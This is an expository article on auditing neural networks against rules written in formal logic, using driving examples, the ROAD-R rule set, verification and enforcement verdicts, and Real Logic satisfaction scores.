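# Auditing neural networks against specifications written in logic

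## What an audit against logical rules consists of

An audit against logical rules checks whether a learned system follows a set of written rules. The system is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. People take the rules from sources such as traffic law or the limits engineers set on a machine. Auditors write them in a formal logic so that a computer can decide, case by case, whether the system's outputs comply.

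### Networks and rules

A neural network is a function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ, which takes a list of m numbers and returns a list of n numbers. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the results and passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. An image enters the network as its pixel values. The synthetic driving scenes in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) measure 469 by 387 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so m is 544,509. None of those numbers represents "pedestrian", which is a large part of what makes the audit difficult.

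Logic starts from statements that are true or false. A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of an item, so pedestrian(x) is true of some images x and false of others. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if ... then") build longer statements. An implication A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it holds whenever A is false. Quantifiers state how many items a formula must hold for. ∀x ("for all x") requires every item, so a single counterexample makes the statement false, and ∃x ("there is an x") requires at least one. A knowledge base is a set of such rules together with facts about some domain. It becomes a specification when someone uses it as the standard for checking a system.

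Consider a driving network that receives one frame from a dashboard camera and returns three numbers between 0 and 1, for pedestrian(x), red_light(x) and go(x). The rule is that if a pedestrian or a red light is in view, the car does not go:

∀x: pedestrian(x) ∨ red_light(x) → ¬go(x)

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule that runs in both directions (↔), so the car must also go when the road is clear. The eight possible cases show what the second direction adds.

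| Pedestrian | Red light | Car goes | One-way rule (→) | Two-way rule (↔) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | holds | broken |
| no | no | yes | holds | holds |
| no | yes | no | holds | holds |
| no | yes | yes | broken | broken |
| yes | no | no | holds | holds |
| yes | no | yes | broken | broken |
| yes | yes | no | holds | holds |
| yes | yes | yes | broken | broken |

A car that never moves obeys the one-way rule. That is acceptable for a safety rule, as long as nobody treats the absence of violations as evidence that the car can drive.

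The example is a cut-down version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving frames. According to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), BDD-OIA has 16,000 frames for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,500 for testing, with four possible actions and 21 yes/no concepts such as "red light" or "road clear". Cars on public roads break rules of this kind. Carrier Management (2025) reported that in October 2025 the US auto safety agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations by Teslas using the company's driver-assistance software. Some of the cars had driven through red lights, and the reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

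### Neuro-symbolic AI

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with knowledge in symbolic form. Researchers use the term loosely, but *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) uses a stricter definition, under which symbolic structures with well-defined meaning must take a direct part in learning or inference. This excludes a language model that only looks things up in a document store.

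Marconato and colleagues describe a common design with two parts. A neural network called the concept extractor turns the image into probabilities for the concepts, and an inference layer combines those probabilities with the rules to reach a decision. Suppose the extractor returns 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so under the two-way rule a probabilistic inference layer gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. Auditors can also check a plain network, which has no inference layer to apply the rules and so can output 0.9 for both red_light and go on the same frame.

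Work on combining neural networks with logic dates back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simple threshold units could compute "and", "or" and "not". It then largely stopped until the 1990s, as *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) recounts. *CPUNeSy* (2026) traces the systems that followed. In 1994, KBANN compiled a set of rules into the wiring of a network and refined them by training. In the 2000s, Markov logic networks and ProbLog attached weights and probabilities to logical statements. Interest declined in the 2010s (*Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence*, 2022), while deep networks succeeded without these methods. Among the newer systems, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) singles out DeepProbLog, which feeds a network's outputs into a probabilistic logic program, and Logic Tensor Networks, whose language,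 Real Logic, gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

### What the auditor has to fix

Every audit requires four choices: which rules to check, how to ground their symbols (what each symbol refers to), which inputs to cover, and what kind of verdict to give. Traditional software verification already makes most of these choices explicit. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the standard form of verification as M ⊨ P, "the system M satisfies the property P", often with a description E of the environment in which the claim should hold. This notation includes almost nothing about grounding, because properties of ordinary software usually refer to variables that the program itself defines.

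Even short knowledge bases need care. In abbreviated form, the BDD-OIA rules include "a green light, following traffic or a clear road implies forward", "a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle implies stop" and "stop implies not forward". Taken literally, these rules allow no action in a scene with both a green light and an obstacle. The auditor also has to decide which background facts count as rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes the same driving task in plain English and, in one version, treats the fact that a light is never red and green at once as background rather than as a rule to encode. Under that choice, a network that reports both colours on one frame violates no rule by doing so.

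The **grounding** links each symbol to the data or network output that gives it a value. For pedestrian(x), the auditor could use a human label, the network's own output, or the settings of the simulator that drew the scene. An audit that uses the network's own output tests whether the network is consistent with itself, while one that uses human labels tests the network against what the labellers recorded. A label may not cover every case its name suggests. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows two BDD-OIA frames with people crossing the road, only one of which is labelled "pedestrian". In the other, the car had stopped for a red light, and the annotators marked pedestrians only when they caused the stop. An auditor who took those labels to mean "pedestrian in view" would test the rule on the wrong frames. The grounding also needs a cut-off, since someone has to decide whether an output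 of 0.5 for go(x) means that the car goes.

**The inputs.** Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write a typical property as

∀x: P(x) → Q(f(x))

where P picks out the inputs the rule covers and Q states what must be true of the network's output. Their oldest benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, among them the distance to another aircraft and the relative speeds. One of its rules is that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here P is a set of intervals on measurements that already have a physical meaning. For camera images nobody can write P so neatly. Most of the possible settings of half a million pixel values are noise that no camera will ever record, and there is no exact definition of the rest. The usual substitute,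 as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, is a collection of small regions around the training images.

A recent audit outside driving includes all four parts. *NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) audited the declared specifications of aircraft, which are data records rather than a network. Its rules were physical and regulatory relations between quantities such as mass and size. It grounded the symbols in the fields of each record and in what a vision module read from photographs. It covered 107 aircraft types, with 16 held out of training for the test. Each constraint was marked as held, violated, or masked if the record lacked a field it needed. On test records with planted errors, the system identified the violated constraint 94.2% of the time, against 79.5% for a classical data-editing method. It identified the altered field in 59.3% of a separately labelled set of errors.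 Because the tolerances came from the records of the training fleet, "violated" partly means "unusual for aircraft like these", and an accurate record of an unusual design could fail.

### Three kinds of verdict

An auditor can measure a network's compliance with a rule on a sample, prove it for a region of inputs, or rely on a design that enforces it. People call the rule "satisfied" in all three cases, although the claims differ a great deal.

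Measurement means running the network on a finite set of cases to calculate either a violation rate, which is the share of cases that break the rule, or a satisfaction score, usually between 0 and 1, for how fully the outputs satisfy it. Suppose testers run the driving network on 4,500 frames that all contain a pedestrian or a red light, and find no violations. If the frames are independent draws from the traffic the car will meet, the true violation rate is below about 1 in 1,500, with 95% confidence. This bound does not rule out violations, and it no longer applies when the traffic changes.

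A proof starts from one frame that shows a red light and covers every image whose pixels each differ from it by no more than a small amount ε. A verifier, a program built for this purpose, tries to show that go(x) stays below the cut-off for all of these images, or else to find a counterexample. There are far too many of them to test one by one, so a proof covers far more than any sample could. The grounding is also fairly solid, because a person has looked at the original frame and a tiny change to the pixels does not remove a traffic light. But the proof applies only to images within ε of that frame, so it does not cover the same junction in the rain.

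Enforcement builds the rule into the network's design. For example, engineers could add a final step that sets go to 0 whenever the network's own value for pedestrian or red_light passes 0.5. The rule then holds for every input, including images of pure noise, but only in terms of the network's own symbols. If a red light fills the frame and the network returns 0.1 for red_light, the final step isn't triggered, the car drives on, and the rule is still formally satisfied. The verdict that covers the most inputs can therefore provide the least assurance about what the car does on the road. Mättas and colleagues sensibly treat every guarantee as limited to a stated property and stated assumptions, never as a claim of global safety.

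### The RAIL assurance scale

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) offers a five-position scale for classifying systems by the assurance they give. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The table below pairs each position with the verdict it could support for the driving rule.

| Position on the scale | How the rule enters | Verdict it can support |
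|---|---|---|
| Requires external validation | It does not; engineers train on examples alone | Measured on a sample |
| Relaxed constraints | Training includes a smooth penalty for breaking the rule | Measured on a sample |
| Mixed constraint handling | Soft penalties sit alongside hard limits on some outputs | Enforced where the limit is hard, measured elsewhere |
| Verified ex-post | A verifier examines the finished network | Proved for the regions examined |
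| Verified by design | The architecture cannot produce a forbidden output | Enforced for every input |

A network trained on a rule, as in the second row, may still break it once training ends, as Belle and Marcus concede even though they favour the approach. The scale also does not rank systems by safety. Chiatti and colleagues put "shield" layers, which give zero probability to forbidden outputs, in the middle of the scale. Such a layer blocks every output it covers, while a network "verified ex-post" may come with proofs for only a few hundred small regions. The preprint *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) adds that verification guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. A system's position on the scale therefore means little unless the auditor also states the grounding and the inputs.

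### What supporters and doubters dispute

Supporters hold that written rules let an auditor check each of a learned system's decisions. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, complain that current governance standards mostly verify an organisation's processes and do not establish whether a system's individual decisions are correct. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) argues that developers should build models with readable checkpoints between input and output, so that investigators can trace a bad outcome to the step that caused it. For the driving network, investigators could tell whether the car failed to detect a red light or detected it and ignored it, two faults that need different repairs.

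Critics reply that the audit checks only the symbols. Marconato and colleagues, who themselves work on neuro-symbolic systems, point out that a network can learn to give right answers through concepts with the wrong meaning, a failure they call a reasoning shortcut. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians is of little use if the pedestrian symbol responds to something else. Recognition is also hard to specify formally. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program an algorithm to steer a rocket but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. *CAMUS* (2019) argues that to state formally that a car's system detected every pedestrian, one must already know where the pedestrians are in the image, and that anyone who could extract this without error would have solved the problem for which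 engineers wanted the network.

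## Writing the rules: what can be specified and what is hard to specify

The driving rule "if a pedestrian or a red light is in view, the car does not go" takes one line of logic, but an engineer and a traffic lawyer could interpret that line differently. The auditor has to settle on one interpretation before testing, because which frames count as violations depends on it.

### From an English sentence to a formula

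Taken literally, red_light(x) is true of any frame that shows a red light, including the light for a side street. A car facing a green light would then have to stop whenever the cross traffic's signal was visible. The video labels that Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, worked with avoid this problem. They have one label for the traffic light that governs the car's own lane and another for all other lights. They also distinguish a pedestrian who is crossing from one who is waiting to cross, meaning someone who stands on the pavement facing the road. With those distinctions the rule becomes

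∀x: crossing_ahead(x) ∨ own_red(x) → ¬go(x)

The word "go" causes more trouble. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and can't stop within one frame. If go(x) means that the wheels are turning, every car breaks the rule in the first frame after a pedestrian steps out. If it means that the network commands acceleration, a car can roll over the crossing at a steady speed without breaking it. For the red light, a better predicate solves this, because an auditor can check frame by frame that the car does not cross the stop line while its light is red:

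∀x: own_red(x) → ¬crosses_line(x)

The half about pedestrians really does need time. Suppose the car is waiting at a crossing and a van hides the pedestrian for a second. The frame-by-frame rule now allows the car to go. A rule over time can require it to wait until the crossing is clear:

G(crossing_ahead → (¬go W clear))

Here G means "at every moment", and p W q means that p holds until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. The drawback is a new predicate, clear, which needs its own grounding.

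Exceptions add more predicates. In many countries an ambulance on a call may pass a red light, so the rule needs an extra condition:

∀x: own_red(x) ∧ ¬on_call(x) → ¬crosses_line(x)

The rule also needs an exception for a police officer waving traffic through. A single predicate, exceptional(x), could cover all such cases, but if the network's own output determines its value, a network that returns 1 for exceptional(x) on every frame can never break the rule.

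Real traffic law requires much more of this work. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examines Virginia's driving code, which has 207 numbered sections. Earlier researchers had picked out 114 that apply to automated driving and translated 6 of them into temporal logic by hand. A language model then listed 352 basic statements that the 114 sections refer to. Each statement needs a grounding before anyone can check a car against it.

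### Which logic to use

The formulas above come from different logics. Propositional logic has only fixed yes/no statements. First-order logic adds objects and quantifiers, temporal logic adds the order of events, and probabilistic logic attaches probabilities to statements. With a more expressive logic, it takes more computation to evaluate a rule on the network's existing outputs and to reason about the rules themselves, for instance to check whether they contradict each other.

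| Logic | What it adds to the driving rule | Evaluating a rule on recorded outputs | Deciding whether a set of rules is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Yes/no statements about one frame | One quick pass | NP-complete: every known method can take exponential time in the worst case |
| First-order | Each pedestrian separately, and which lane a light governs | One check per combination of objects: 400 for a rule about pairs among 20 objects | Undecidable in general; reduces to the propositional case when the list of objects is fixed |
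| Temporal (linear) | "Until", "always", "within three seconds" | One pass over the recording | PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete |
| Probabilistic | How likely it is that the rule holds, given an unsure network | A sum over every outcome that satisfies the rule, which is #P-hard | As for the logic underneath |

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be quick to solve in practice. For each prediction that broke any of their 243 propositional rules, Giunchiglia and colleagues had to find the nearest prediction that obeyed them all. That problem is also NP-complete, yet a standard solver took at most about a thousandth of a second.

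A less obvious drawback of a probabilistic rule is that its value depends on assumptions about independence. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule close to the running example: a red light or a car in front implies braking, and the car accelerates exactly when it does not brake. Suppose the networks return 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. If braking and accelerating are two outcomes of a single choice, the rule holds whenever the car brakes (0.7) and also when it accelerates on a clear road (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024), for a total of 0.724. If all four are independent events, the probability that the car brakes and does not accelerate is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that it accelerates without braking on a clear road is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.007,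 for a total of about 0.497. Manginas and colleagues require the probability to stay above 0.5, so these outputs pass only under the first assumption.

None of the four logics distinguishes, in its plain form, what is true from what ought to be. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians do not always do so, and noted that such rules would need additional operators.

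### Sensor readings and things in pictures

Rules about sensor readings, like those for the aircraft collision-avoidance network, can be exact because their terms are physical measurements. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write that such rules tend to forbid unsafe actions and allow any others. For example, when an intruder is nearby, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" but may choose any of the four turns.

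A rule about a stop sign has no such terms, since nobody can define a stop sign in pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second network as the predicate. Engineers train a network g only to recognise stop signs and check the driving network f against the rule

g(x) = "yes" → f(x) = "decelerate"

Both sides now refer to network outputs, so a verifier can work with the rule, but the verdict depends on the accuracy of g. If g misses one stop sign in 50, the rule doesn't apply to those frames, and if f misses the same signs, perhaps because branches partly cover them, the audit can't detect the failure. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. Using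 a reference network seems the most practical way to state such a rule, but the reference network also needs checking.

Many researchers avoid the problem by verifying robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input leaves the output almost the same. This property can be specified without naming any concept. *Logic and Neural Networks*, by Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, records the views of 38 researchers who met in February 2025. The verification group concluded that the field focuses too much on a narrow set of properties that may not be useful enough in practice to justify the effort. A speaker on autonomous trains said the two main obstacles to certification were writing formal specifications and the amount of computation required.

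### The embedding gap

Even an exact rule about a sensor has to pass through a translation, because a network rarely receives metres. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give a small example. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing cross-wind, and a network corrects its sideways velocity using the current and the previous sensor reading of its distance from the centre line. The system should guarantee that if the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25, the car never leaves the road. Their proof needs the controller c to obey one condition. Whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y both lie within 3.25 metres of the centre (half the road plus the sensor error),

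|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

An engineer can read this and argue about it. The network, however, receives each reading rescaled by (x + 4)/8, so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. With a and b for the rescaled readings and v for the output, the verifier has to search for values of a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which

v + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25 or v + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75

A reader could not tell from these numbers that they concern a road. If engineers later retrained the network on readings rescaled from the range −3.5 to 3.5 and kept the old query, the query's input bounds would reach only 2.84 metres from the centre. The verifier could still return "proved", but the proof would cover the wrong range of positions on the road.

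The full argument has three steps. First, someone proves that the car stays on the road if the controller obeys the condition in metres. They then prove that the condition on rescaled numbers implies the one in metres, and finally that the network obeys the condition on rescaled numbers. Proof assistants, which are programs for building proofs, are good at the first step but can't handle large networks. Network verifiers are good at the last step but work only with ranges of numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for the middle step the **embedding gap**. In their tool, Vehicle, an engineer writes the rule once, in metres, along with the rescaling formula, and a compiler produces the verifier's query.

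The translation can also allow inputs that correspond to no real situation. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes/no input coded as 0 and 1. Verification takes much more computation as the number of options grows if only those two values are allowed, so people usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the verifier can then return a meaningless counterexample such as 0.97. They also find that the standard query language, VNN-LIB, needs a couple of thousand lines to express a one-line robustness formula for a small image. A VNN-LIB query can refer to only one network, so a rule that mentions two, like the one for stop signs, can't be written directly. Manginas and colleagues avoided this limit by joining two networks and the compiled rule into a single graph before passing it to the verifier.

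Vehicle helps only when someone can write the translation down, so, as Daggitt and colleagues concede, it does not apply easily to computer vision.

### ROAD-R, a published rule set

ROAD-R, by Giunchiglia and colleagues, adds 243 propositional rules to 22 videos of road traffic, each about eight minutes long. Annotators drew a box around each road user or traffic light and gave it labels from a list of 41: 10 kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations. The rules specify which labels can occur together. Of these rules, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on one traffic light. Two require certain labels: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. The other 27 link an action to the agents that can perform it, or an agent to the actions it can perform. Together the rules allow 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible label combinations, about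 one in 440,000.

The rules were written by hand, and any that followed from others were removed. Of the rest, only those that every human label in the dataset satisfied were kept. This last step makes the rules fit the labels, including their mistakes. For example, it removed the plainly correct rule "an agent cannot move towards and move away at once" because some mislabelled boxes broke it.

The team then tested six video networks that were current at the time. More than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. Much of this figure probably comes from boxes where the network detected too little. Contradictions should become rarer as the cut-off rises, because a forbidden pair needs two labels above it, yet the overall rate went up. At a cut-off of 1, no label passes and every prediction breaks exactly two rules,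 those that require an agent and a location. Most predictions in the test also broke roughly two rules. Contradictions did occur, and at a cut-off of 0.5 all six networks labelled some traffic light both red and green. An auditor should report violations rule by rule, since a single total mixes missing labels with contradictory ones.

Later work has mostly used the rules to improve accuracy. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, allowed training on all 243 rules with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, where the standard method could handle at most 40. With a fifth of the human labels, training on the rules raised detection accuracy from 26.8 to 30.8 out of 100. With all the labels, only one of three ways of translating the rules helped, by about one point. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tested a network whose final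 layer rules out forbidden combinations. The network scored only 0.31 out of 1 on the paper's version of ROAD-R, on a measure that counts both missed and false labels, so obeying the rules evidently does not make a network good at recognising what is on the road.

The 243 rules also concern only what appears in the camera's images and place no limit on how the car drives. A network could satisfy all of them even if the car ran red lights.

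### Checking the rules before the network

A rule set can be faulty in ways that no test of the network will reveal. The basic check is for consistency, in which a solver looks for at least one outcome that satisfies every rule. Passing this check means little. For example, adding "a green light implies go" and "an ambulance behind implies go" to the original rule gives a consistent set, because an empty road with a green light satisfies all three rules. But like the BDD-OIA rules, this set leaves some scenes with no allowed action. To find them, the auditor has to check every scene, and there are twelve if a light is never red and green at once.

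| Light | Neither | Ambulance behind | Pedestrian ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no rule applies | go | stop | conflict |
| Red | stop | conflict | stop | conflict |
| Green | go | go | conflict | conflict |

In five of the twelve scenes every action breaks a rule, so any network tested on them would commit a violation. In one other scene the rules require nothing.

Rules can also have unintended consequences, and ROAD-R has several examples. One rule allows only cyclists and six kinds of motor vehicle to brake, and another states that a cyclist cannot brake. The two rules are consistent, but together they imply that only motor vehicles brake, so a network that correctly detects a braking cyclist violates the specification. Another rule forbids red and amber on the same light, but the videos come from Oxford, and British traffic lights show red and amber together just before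 green. ROAD-R also treats "car" and "emergency vehicle" as mutually exclusive and counts police cars as emergency vehicles, so an auditor who added a rule about all cars would unknowingly exempt police cars.

Some rules have a condition that no permitted prediction can meet. For example, the set already forbids braking cyclists, so adding "a braking cyclist keeps to the cycle lane" would test nothing. The auditor can find such rules by using a solver to check, for each rule, whether any permitted outcome makes its condition true. The auditor should also count how many test frames trigger each rule, because a rule about ambulances is untested if no frame contains an ambulance.

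Redundant rules distort the count of violations because one mistake can break several of them. Giunchiglia and colleagues used a solver to check for redundancy, but their published list still contains "a car cannot signal red". This follows from three other rules: only traffic lights signal red, and a car is neither of the two kinds of traffic light. A network that labels one box as car, traffic light and red therefore breaks two rules with one mistake. The list has similar redundant rules for buses, cyclists and pedestrians.

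Gaps are the hardest fault to find because a solver has nothing to compare the rules with. A second rule set, written independently, can serve as a reference. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* counts the outcomes that each set allows. A rule set is *permissive* if it allows everything the reference allows and more, *strict* if it allows only part of what the reference allows, and *incomparable* if it allows some outcomes the reference forbids and forbids some the reference allows. In the running example, the one-way driving rule allows five of the eight cases and the two-way rule allows four of those five, so the one-way rule is permissive by a factor of 1.25 when the two-way rule is the reference.

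In that benchmark, which used rule sets written by language models, permissive errors did little harm to the finished predictors. One set allowed 1.75 times as many outcomes as it should have, and the score fell by at most 0.03. A strict set that kept only 2% of the valid outcomes lowered the score by 0.11. In an audit, permissive errors are more dangerous than strict ones, because people investigate the false alarms that a strict rule raises but have no reason to look for the bad behaviour that a loose rule lets pass.

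### Conflicts, exceptions and missing rules

To remove the five conflicts in the table, the auditor has to rank the rules. If pedestrians and red lights come first, the other two rules need extra conditions:

green ∧ ¬pedestrian → go

ambulance ∧ ¬pedestrian ∧ ¬red → go

The rules now require the car to stop in all five scenes. The solver can confirm that the conflicts are gone, but not that the ranking is right, which is a question of law and ethics. The auditor also can't just add the exceptions as new rules, because in classical logic an added rule never cancels an old one. Each exception means editing the rule it limits and running all the checks again. Defeasible logics allow explicit priorities between rules, but the verdict then depends on the priorities too, so people have to review them as carefully as the rules.

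No check establishes that a rule set is complete. Giunchiglia and colleagues state that theirs is not guaranteed to be, and compare writing rules to setting requirements for ordinary software, which developers settle with the people the system affects. A passed audit therefore supports a claim about the listed rules only. ROAD-R lacks the rule about moving towards and away, so a network could give the same car both labels without a violation. An auditor who tested a car against only the six hand-translated sections of the Virginia code would leave the other 108 applicable sections untested.

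## Computing a satisfaction score

A network usually gives a number, rather than a yes or no, for each symbol in a rule. For one frame it might return 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "stop", and the auditor has to work out how well the frame satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops". Rounding both numbers at a cut-off of 0.5 would make the frame a violation. A satisfaction score instead combines the unrounded numbers, using formulas in place of "and", "or", "if" and "for all".

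One such set of formulas is Real Logic, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced in *Logic Tensor Networks*. In a longer paper with the same short title, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) gave it the operators that recent work still uses.

### One rule on one scene

The first step is to ground the symbols. In Real Logic, a variable such as x stands for a finite list of items, here four frames from the dashboard camera, so "for all x" covers only those four frames. A predicate is a function that returns a number from 0 to 1, here an output of the network. Badreddine and colleagues describe this number as a degree of confidence that the statement is true.

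The connectives then become arithmetic. For two truth values a and b,

¬a = 1 − a

a ∧ b = ab

a ∨ b = a + b − ab

a → b = 1 − a + ab

When every input is 0 or 1, these formulas give the ordinary truth tables. The last formula follows from the others, because "if a then b" means the same as "not a, or b".

Suppose the driving network returns the values below. It outputs go(x), and stop(x) is short for ¬go(x), so a value of 0.7 for go gives 0.3 for stop.

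| Scene | Pedestrian | Stop | Pedestrian → stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 − 0.9 + 0.855 = 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.955 |

Scene 2 is the problem, because the network is fairly sure there is a pedestrian and still favours going. In scenes 3 and 4 the car also keeps going, but the rule scores high because its condition is mostly false.

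These operators do not preserve every law of classical logic. For example, "If there is a pedestrian, there is a pedestrian" is always true in classical logic, but it scores 1 − 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.84 in scene 2. Badreddine and colleagues list the laws that fail, including the law of excluded middle ("a or not a").

### From four scenes to one score

In classical logic "for all x" amounts to one long "and", so one way to combine the four values is to multiply them, which gives 0.369. The product is useless on a large test set, because 4,500 frames scoring 0.99 each would give about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The minimum is 0.44 here, but it depends only on the worst scene.

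Badreddine and colleagues use a formula that lies between the mean and the minimum. It averages the errors, meaning the distances from 1, after raising them to a power p:

∀x: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

For p = 2, the squares of the errors 0.045, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.045 add up to 0.324. Their mean is 0.081, which has a square root of 0.285, so the score is 1 − 0.285 = 0.715. With p = 1, the formula gives the plain mean, 0.818. With p = 5 it gives 0.576, and as p grows the score approaches the minimum of 0.44.

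"There is an x" has a matching formula, which approaches the maximum as p grows:

∃x: ( (1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

An auditor could use it to ask whether there is a scene with a pedestrian in which the car does not stop. The values of pedestrian ∧ ¬stop are the four errors above, so for p = 2 the answer is 0.285. This number and the score of the rule always add up to 1 when both use the same p.

The choice of p determines how much exceptions count. Badreddine and colleagues mostly train with p = 2 and switch to p = 5 when they check a rule afterwards, because an outlier matters more in a check. In an example about friendships, they use p = 6 for the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend, because these two rules should have no exceptions. *sLTN* (2026) allows a separate p for each dimension of the data, so an auditor of driving videos could be strict across the frames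 of one clip and more lenient across clips. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the same two formulas to loan applications.

Badreddine and colleagues also shift the truth values slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep training stable. As a result, even a rule the network obeys perfectly scores just under 1.

### Guarded quantifiers

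Scenes 3 and 4 raise the score although they hardly test the rule. A guarded quantifier leaves them out by applying "for all" only to the items that meet a condition:

∀x: pedestrian(x) > 0.5 (stop(x))

Only scenes 1 and 2 pass the guard, and the mean of their values for stop is (0.95 + 0.3)/2 = 0.625, compared with 0.818 for the unguarded rule. With p = 2, the guarded score is 0.504. "For all x that meet the condition" and "for all x, if x meets the condition" are equivalent in classical logic, but they can differ in Real Logic even when the condition is strictly true or false. Badreddine and colleagues give a three-item example in which the implication scores 0.833 and the guarded version scores 0.75.

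The guard needs its own grounding. If a human labeller marked a pedestrian in scene 3, where the network returned only 0.1, a guard that uses the labels covers three scenes. Scene 3 then scores 0.2, compared with 0.92 under the unguarded formula, and the mean drops to (0.95 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.483.

If no scene passes the guard, Badreddine and colleagues set "for all" to 1 and "there is" to 0. A "for all" rule about pedestrians would therefore get a perfect score on a test set without pedestrians, which is one more reason to count the frames that trigger each rule. *sLTN* also allows a guard to supply weights. Weighting each scene by its value for pedestrian avoids a sharp cut-off at 0.5 and gives 1.12/1.85 = 0.605.

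### Other formulas for "if"

Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, has several formulas for implication. Badreddine and colleagues list five, and they give different results for the same network outputs.

| Implication | Formula for a → b | Scene 2 | Mean of the four scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, b) | 0.3 | 0.775 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.3 | 0.825 |
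| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.375 | 0.844 |
| Reichenbach (used above) | 1 − a + ab | 0.44 | 0.818 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The Gödel, Goguen and Łukasiewicz formulas give scene 3 a full 1 because its value for stop, though low, exceeds its value for pedestrian. The reason for preferring the Reichenbach formula concerns training more than auditing. Basciano and colleagues explain that a change in b always changes the Reichenbach value in proportion to a, whereas the Goguen and Łukasiewicz values stay constant once b exceeds a.

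The original 2016 version of Real Logic left the choice open, and its experiment used the Łukasiewicz formula with a harmonic mean. On the four scenes, that combination gives 0.8. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez also allowed each rule to have an interval of acceptable truth values and measured error as the distance from that interval. If the auditor required 0.9 to 1 in every scene, scene 2 would fall short by 0.4 and the other three would pass. For an audit, an interval has an advantage over a bare average because someone has to decide in advance which truth values are acceptable.

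*NeuPSL* (Pryor, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) also builds on the Łukasiewicz formula, but calculates a penalty instead of a score. For this rule the penalty is max(0, a − b), optionally squared, multiplied by a weight for the rule's importance. Scene 2 has a penalty of 0.5, or 0.25 when squared, and the other scenes have none. Penalties are added across scenes and rules, so the total has no fixed upper limit and an auditor can't compare it directly with a score between 0 and 1.

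### From one rule to a knowledge base

The last step combines the scores of all the rules into one number, which Badreddine and colleagues call SatAgg. They usually apply the "for all" formula again with p = 2. If the pedestrian rule scores 0.715 and a rule about red lights scores 0.95, the errors are 0.285 and 0.05, and the knowledge base scores about 0.80.

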